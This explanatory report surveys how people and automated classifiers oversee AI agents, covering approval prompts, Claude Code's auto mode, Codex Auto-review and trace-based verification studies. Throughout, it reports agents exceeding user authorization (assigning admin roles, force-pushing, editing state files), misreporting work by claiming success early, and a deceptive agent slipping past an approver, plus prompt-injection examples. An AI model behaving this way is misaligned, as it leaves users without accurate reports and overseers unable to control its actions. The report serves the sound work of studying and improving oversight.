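People without technical training are even less able to judge shell commands. Anthropic decided that users of Cowork, its agent for general office work, should not have to do so, and confined the agent's code to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. Unreadable commands are a less convincing explanation for the 1,053 testers' results if the testers could recognize the danger that Anthropic considered clear.

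Approval prompts usually interrupt people who are doing something else. To judge a prompt properly, they have to remember what they asked for and work out why the agent proposed the action. Then they have to return to their own task. Approving takes one click and lets the work continue, while refusing may mean explaining what to do instead. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that with careful review, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent. Others said they approved requests or skipped review because they were in a hurry to deliver.

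These causes reinforce one another. A parent who gets the eleventh approval request of the evening during dinner has less time to read it, has already seen ten harmless ones, and may not understand the description without having followed what the agent was doing.

### Changing the prompt

Better design can make people more careful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points to a 2013 field study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, which found that their effectiveness depended strongly on how they were designed. Its own experiment applies the idea to agents. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four prompts:

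| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

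In the earlier supplier invoice example, the person would see the instruction to send only summary totals quoted in the last prompt, along with a note that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows. They would still have to decide whether sending it would break the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organizing them is uncertain, at 7.9 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval −3.8 to 19.7). When the violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either the log or the consequence prompt. Only 20 people used each prompt, and the experiment can't show whether they would stay as careful if malicious requests were rare.

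Even if the gains held up, consequence prompts would take longer to answer. At the median speeds, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and about 55 minutes with the consequence prompt. The extra time might be worthwhile for a few risky actions, but few developers would accept it for every file edit. The consequence prompt therefore needs some other mechanism to keep the number of prompts down.

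Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It does not report whether people then looked more closely at the prompts that remained.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found no improvement in protection when users set their own permission rules. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve every action, and some saw only the actions that a model flagged for human review. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began.

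| How decisions were made | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among the people who had to approve everything. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules, a person had approved 133. Setting a rule first may have made people feel that the matter was under control, but the experiment did not test this.

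Assignment was not fully random, because recruitment continued for the standing-rules group alone after the others had stopped. A session with at most 18 prompts is also too short to test for long-term fatigue. These limitations call for some caution, but cutting the number of prompts by about 40% did not make people more likely to catch overreach.

Inattention probably doesn't explain all of the approvals. Among people who had to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. They seem to have judged whether the action was a good idea rather than whether it was part of the task. A parent might likewise approve a discounted museum membership because it sounds worthwhile, and only later remember that the errand was to buy four tickets.

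## Automated checks that approve actions in a person's place

Because people approve so many dangerous requests, some developers now let a model make most approval decisions. Unlike Magentic-UI's judge, which only decides whether to ask a person about an action, this model also decides whether the action runs. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of a set of planted commands, while Anthropic's testers approved most of them.

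### How auto mode decides

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one allowing a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

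Auto mode suspends users' broader permission rules, such as one that lets the agent run anything in Python. Under those rules, the commands most able to do damage would bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning adds time and expense only to the few that look risky.

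In that second stage, the model compares the action with more than twenty block rules, such as those against irreversible deletion and turning off security logs. It then looks for exceptions and considers what the user asked for. It is supposed to judge an action by its effect, whatever the command looks like. A person who sees "python3 setup.py" in a prompt has to guess what the file does, but if the agent wrote that file earlier in the session, the classifier can read the code. It can't do this for a file that the agent downloaded.

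### What the approver reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an overeager agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a classifier that read this might approve the action.

The software also removes the results of tool calls, where prompt injections usually arrive, from the classifier's input. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier does not receive the page. It can still block the action because the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user did not mention. A separate scanner checks the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

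Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when the inputs included the agent's messages and the tool results. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Without the results, the classifier can lack information it needs to judge an action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job," and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier can check which job the agent is trying to delete, but not whether the name came from the search or the agent made it up. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code now fills one gap of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software itself checks whether there is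 any and passes the result to the classifier.

OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, the automated approver in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model also reads the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. It could check where the job name came from, but a persuasive agent or a malicious page could also more easily mislead it. When a testing company hired by Anthropic tried the same prompt injections on both products, fewer succeeded against auto mode. But the agents ran on different models, and Claude resisted these attacks far better than Codex's model even when neither had an approver, so the result does not show which choice works better.

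### How the approver reads consent

The classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete branches (separate versions of a project's code) in bulk, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In one incident, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request.

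Under this approach, a parent's request to buy four museum tickets would authorize the agent to buy the tickets but not a family membership, however good the discount. Many people do not make this distinction themselves, such as those in the earlier experiment who let the agent phone the airport.

A user can approve a blocked action in the chat, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, the user can approve a force-push, which replaces the shared history of a project's code and can erase other people's work, by writing "force-push this branch", but "you can force-push" is not enough. Each approval normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organization, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

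Users can also set limits in the chat, such as "don't push." The classifier enforces a limit until the user lifts it, even if Claude decides the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose a limit if compaction removes the message that set it. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent disappeared this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee, because Claude Code enforces deny rules without consulting the classifier.

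Consent becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so an order the first agent invented can look like a request from the person. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the person said. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the report.

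### When control returns to the person

The session usually continues after a block. Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user receives approval prompts again. Users cannot change these thresholds. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

This makes the approver's mistakes less disruptive, since an agent whose action is wrongly blocked often only has to try again. But repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to get a dangerous action approved. Suppose an agent tries three dangerous routes to the same goal, and each has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier. If the chances are independent, at least one attempt gets through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The threshold limits the number of attempts, but only if the classifier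 recognizes them as dangerous.

Codex similarly stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewing model also reviews the retry and may still deny it.

### Why most misses are about consent

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous ones it let through.

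| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% figure is precise, at least for Anthropic's own staff. The 17% figure is based on about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic could only use cases in which an agent had attempted something dangerous and someone had noticed.

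In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or force-push, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push. In another, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

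The first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second stage released about another 10% of them, all of which the first stage had flagged. The second stage's careful reasoning removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also caused more than half of the misses, apparently by inferring consent that hadn't been given.

In an independent test of this weakness, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for work on running software systems. Each request made the user's goal clear but left out something important, such as which resources to change or how much risk to accept. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorization.

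Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviews edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. On cleanup tasks, when the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead, which could have the same effect as the command.

The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so users could infer almost nothing from a block about whether the action was authorized.

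Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested an early version. But vague requests are common in ordinary use, and a developer who writes "clean up the old test data" cannot count on the classifier to work out which data they meant.

### A thousand actions with five dangerous ones

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and manual approval would prompt a person about each one. The automated approver blocks 83% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. The person approves every harmless action and catches either 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, or 90%, an invented figure for a careful reviewer.

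| Who decides | Prompts | Dangerous actions that run (person catches 13.6%) | Dangerous actions that run (person catches 90%) | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approver alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Person decides only on flagged actions | 8 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0 |

The rates come from different test sets, so the table is only an illustration. The 13.6% comes from planted commands, the 17% miss rate from 52 real overeager actions, and the 0.4% from employees' everyday work. On the planted commands, the approver's miss rate was 11%.

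The approver lets through about a fifth as many dangerous actions as the careless reviewer, without prompting the user. A person reviewing all 1,000 prompts would have to catch more than 83% of the dangerous actions to do better than the approver.

In the last row, the person sees only flagged actions, so this arrangement cannot stop more dangerous actions than the approver does alone. The person never sees the 0.9 dangerous actions that the approver missed, and may approve some of the 4.1 that it would have blocked. But the person can also approve the four harmless actions that were flagged, and some "dangerous" ones that they did want.

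The person would probably do better with these eight prompts than with a thousand. About half of the eight would be dangerous, and in the earlier experiments where dangerous requests were that common, people refused roughly half to two-thirds of them. If the person refused 60%, 2.5 dangerous actions would run, which is much better than a careless person reviewing everything but still worse than the approver alone. It therefore makes sense that auto mode lets the agent look for another way first and asks the person only after blocks accumulate, so that careless clicks cannot undo every block.

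### From an option to the default

Automated approval spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for one subscription type, and Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. In Claude Code, auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan for people using a terminal or the VS Code editor, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's settings for protected health information.

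Anthropic's published figures are for Claude Code, where most risky actions are text commands and version control can reverse many mistakes. They are weak evidence about how often an approver would catch mistakes outside coding, such as buying the parent the wrong museum tickets or sending an email to the wrong person.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. This is convenient, but it gives the user fewer chances to say what they want.

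OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. In Codex, most work takes place in a sandbox, and the agent has to request permission for anything outside it. Auto-review sends these requests to a second model instead of a person, and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions:

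| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. But most of the work needed no approval, manual or automated, because the sandbox already limited what could go wrong. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, rather than have the reviewing model repeatedly approve the same requests.

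Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behavior. This figure is hardly comparable with auto mode's 83% on real examples, because the examples were different and Anthropic's sample was small. In adversarial tests, automated approvers have stopped most attacks, but testers have still found ways past them.

### Whether a model should replace the human approver

Supporters of automated approval argue that the person is still in charge because they choose the task, set the boundaries and answer the questions that the approver cannot settle. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, makes Anthropic's case that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A person who no longer has to approve hundreds of routine commands could give more thought to the plan or to the few requests that remain.

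It is less clear whether people use the time this way. Anthropic has shown that the approver catches more planted commands than its testers did, but not that users of auto mode oversee anything else more carefully. Setting the boundaries also takes some effort and skill, because the approver trusts only the project folder and its connected online repositories by default, and the user or their employer has to describe any other trusted systems in writing.

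The company Backslash Security accepts that the classifier is almost certainly better than the person it replaces, but calls this "a low bar." It asks whether people should trust one AI model to secure another. A user who clicks "approve," even carelessly, gives permission. An automated approver can only infer whether the user has already given it. If it wrongly infers that they have, the action runs without the user's permission and perhaps without their knowledge.

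The agent and the approver may also make the same mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations stops it from persuading the classifier, but doesn't help if both models misread a vague request in the same way. Tests can miss these shared failures too. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. A problem that nobody noticed could not have entered the test set, so the 17% figure may understate how often the classifier misses the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

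A deliberately deceptive agent would be even harder to catch. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including of the agent's reasoning.

Neither company claims that an approver guarantees safety. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." When it made the mode the default in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Users can write an "ask" rule that always sends certain commands to them for approval.

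These rules also have limits. A rule for "git push," the usual command for uploading code, does not match every way of writing the command, so Anthropic suggests that anyone who needs a stricter checkpoint use a separate program that inspects the whole command. A command that matches an ask rule goes to the person instead of the classifier, which adds protection only if the person reads the prompt more carefully than the testers did. This is more likely if the rule covers only a few important commands.

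The software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds auto mode better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. He is most worried about prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation that auto mode prevents it. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing the code. The second package then sends out all the data it can reach. The command would look like an ordinary setup step, and Willison is not sure how any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. If the second package runs in a sandbox with no private data, it can't leak any, even if the approver allows it to run.

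## Checking the agent's finished work

A parent can approve every step of the museum booking and still end up with useless tickets. Suppose the agent opens the museum's own website, selects Saturday the 12th, adds the right tickets and shows an accurate summary, which the parent reads and approves before the agent pays. But the museum is closed that day for a private event. It has posted a notice on its visitor information page, but its ticket calendar still accepts bookings. Because every step looked reasonable, neither an action guard nor an attentive parent would have stopped the booking.

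Verification means checking whether the finished result is correct and is what the user asked for, whereas approving an action settles only whether that action should go ahead. Verification can depend on facts that did not appear in any prompt, such as opening hours. Many people leave all their checking until the end. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents work and talked mostly about reviewing the output afterward.

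### What a person can check with

When Magentic-UI finishes a task, it shows a final answer and any files it made. The user can then review the trace, the record of plan steps, actions, explanations and screenshots that an agent leaves. Magentic-UI collapses the actions under each completed step, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The user can also ask follow-up questions. The system answers immediately if it can, and starts a new round of planning if the answer requires more actions.

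The final answer is the agent's own account of its work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, typically by claiming success too early. That share grew over time, even as developers objected less often. The figure covers only problems developers noticed and complained about, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are false in general.

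Omissions are hard to see in a trace because it lists only what the agent did. The trace of the museum booking would include twenty actions but not the page with the closure notice, which the agent never opened. Screenshots are better evidence than the agent's descriptions because the software captures them directly, but they also cover only the pages the agent opened. Asking "Is the museum open on the 12th?" would expose the problem, but the parent would have to think of that question first, which is the hard part.

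### Small errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well traces help people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

The first appears to be the same study of Magentic-UI that Mozannar and colleagues drew on, in which participants ran three errands at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got these results:

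| Errand | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| Collect all of a website's tuna appetizer recipes | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The agent's most common error in the aquarium task, made six times, was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The ten failures therefore include errors that participants noticed but could not get fixed, as well as errors they missed.

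In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. During the aquarium task, another participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely. This saves time but can miss errors, such as a guessed ticket price that still produces a plausible total.

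### When the standard of correctness changes

Some of these tasks had no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed the missing youth price, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. One participant received five of the six matching recipes and considered that "probably good enough." Others changed their requirements after seeing some results, for example by ordering more food after seeing the menu.

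Agents often settle such questions without mentioning them. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington state when it used the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which lists all prices on one page. On the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that they lived elsewhere. Its assumption seems to have depended on which option took less work.

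Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain critical even as models improve, partly because of these personal and shifting standards. A better agent would find the youth price and might ask where the family lives, but it could not know in advance that a parent will change their mind after seeing the total.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

In the second study, participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

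- A flowchart showed the main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that linked to highlighted screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one completed, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

For the museum booking, a specification might list "tickets are for Saturday the 12th" as a requirement and "the museum keeps its usual Saturday hours" as an assumption.

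| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. The comparison is rough because each summary came with a different set of three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. Each percentage in the first column also comes from only about 23 judgments, so the flowchart and the specification differ by about six judgments.

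Six participants cited the agent's process as a reason for accepting wrong answers. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Accuracy on wrong answers was lowest with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most. But the specification left out the process, and that caused problems too. Some people found the specification disjointed, and they went back to the full trace more often with it than with the other summaries.

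### A faster interface that caught no more errors

The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked each requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5.

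The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when people identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
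| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who identified an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Accuracy hardly changed, differing by only two answers out of 48, but when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in it was more than a point higher. All three intervals are wide. Those for time and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it, so a larger study could find no time saving, or a useful gain in accuracy.

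The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They made two more correct judgments with the new interface, but only because they accepted more right answers. The new interface did not help them catch any more errors.

The icons may explain the extra confidence. They were based on the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the interface displayed a green check mark. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

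### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible failure in two, and had a silent defect in two. Automatic checks caught the visible failures, and a comment explained each one, but the checks missed the silent defects. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

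One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The flawed code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who paid $50 and got it all back would still appear to have paid $50.

Participants readily handled visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded.

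Most of them had done some checking:

| How far the person got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

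Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, were unlikely to expose the refund defect. A diagnostic check would be to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. A person needs some idea of what could be wrong to think of that check. One participant said of the test cases and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

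Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Learning that the agent had failed seemed to make people more careful, at least for a while. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers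 planted. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Both sets of studies suggest that people treat a reasonable-looking process as evidence of a correct result. This is partly justified, because a sound method makes a correct result more likely. But the method can look the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. For example, finding the ticket prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the cost of the passes is the right way to answer the aquarium question, even if the agent made up one of the prices. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done.

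A missing step can be especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. When a step was missing, they seemed to assume it was too obvious to mention. A parent might likewise assume the agent had checked the opening hours.

An explanation can also sway people who know something the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

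Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. There were 25 people in each group. Their reported results imply these acceptance rates:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
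| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. That seems slightly too harsh, since both raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. But only the two-sided arguments helped people reject wrong answers, and that six-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

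### Showing assumptions and sources

The two-sided arguments suggest that an agent should also give reasons to doubt its answer. A list of assumptions partly does this, and it can show what the agent did not do. One participant in the second trace study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other summaries sounded confident. A final answer for the museum booking could include "I did not check for special closures."

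Such a list helps only if it includes the assumption that matters. Participants in the third study worried that a short list left out details. Some also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work.

Designers can also attach a source to each claim. *Waypoint* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that explanations make people accept AI recommendations, right or wrong, while sources can help people trust the right ones. But in *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, people did not always trust the better of two answers. On factual and technical questions, sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation, and people largely ignored them on subjective questions.

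People can also trust an answer too much just because it comes with evidence. One participant in the trace studies accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." A link to the museum's calendar would be evidence that tickets were on sale for the 12th, but not that the museum would be open.

### Tests

A test checks the result directly, so it doesn't matter how sensible the process looked. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the billing defect, whatever the agent says about its code. Similarly, the parent can open the museum's visitor page or phone the museum.

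If the agent writes the tests, though, somebody has to judge whether they are any good. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions, which are statements in code that should be true of a function's output. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing, and they were equally confident about both. Explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit, and poor explanations made people more confident than having none.

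It is probably safer for a person to decide what to test before seeing the agent's work. They can then base the tests on what the task requires, without being influenced by the agent's solution.

A failed test also may not reveal the cause. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task. Many faults in the code could produce the same output, so people could see that something was wrong but couldn't identify the fault.

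### Monitors for decisions the user never saw

A person can't verify a decision they don't know about. Another model could read the agent's work and point out the choices that deserve a second look. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test how well models do this for software. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor has to find important behavior in the code that the remaining text does not specify.
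- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to the code that contradict the documentation but still pass the existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

They also wrote a program that organizes the evidence before the monitor reads it. For a coding session, it groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, links related groups, and keeps references to the original record.

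On FeedbackTrace, organizing the evidence improved seven of the eight models' scores for identifying the decision, but the best score was still only about 0.52 out of 1. The instructions also told the monitor that every session contained such a decision. In practice, a monitor has to work out whether there is anything to report, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test on 50 sessions that warranted an alert and 50 that did not:

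| Monitor | Alerts when warranted (original record) | Alerts when warranted (organized evidence) | False alarms (original record) | False alarms (organized evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Luna raised an alert for almost every session, so its alerts were nearly useless. GLM-5.3 was the most selective but missed almost half of the important decisions. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained a decision that the user should see, GLM-5.3 with organized evidence would flag about five of those sessions and about 14 of the other 90. Only around one alert in four would be worth reading. Users might start to dismiss these alerts, as they do with approval prompts.

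Better searching alone is unlikely to solve this, because in every FeedbackTrace failure the researchers examined, the relevant evidence was already in the monitor's input. The model failed to recognize which decision mattered or to describe it fully.

A monitor can still catch problems that a careful reader of the final answer would miss. The researchers added a review step, based on the same method, to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex was choosing between versions of a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. A version trained with extra data got 90 of 120 validation examples right, compared with 86 for the original. Codex adopted this version and reported an improvement when it worked without the review. With the review, it found that eight of the 80 added training examples were altered copies of validation examples, which made the test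 unfair, so it told the user and kept the original version.

The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without it, so it is unclear how often the review would help. In another of the five tasks, the plan did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy itself and explained the assumption afterward, whereas with the review it first asked the user, who also chose accuracy.

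## Supervising several agents at once

An agent that is slower than a person can still save them time if they do something else while it works. Suppose the parent needs ten minutes to buy the museum tickets by hand, while the agent takes fifteen and needs four minutes of the parent's attention. The parent loses five minutes by watching the whole run but saves six by making dinner in the meantime. If two more agents handle similar errands at the same time, such as booking trains and a restaurant, the parent could save eighteen minutes, assuming that switching between agents takes no time.

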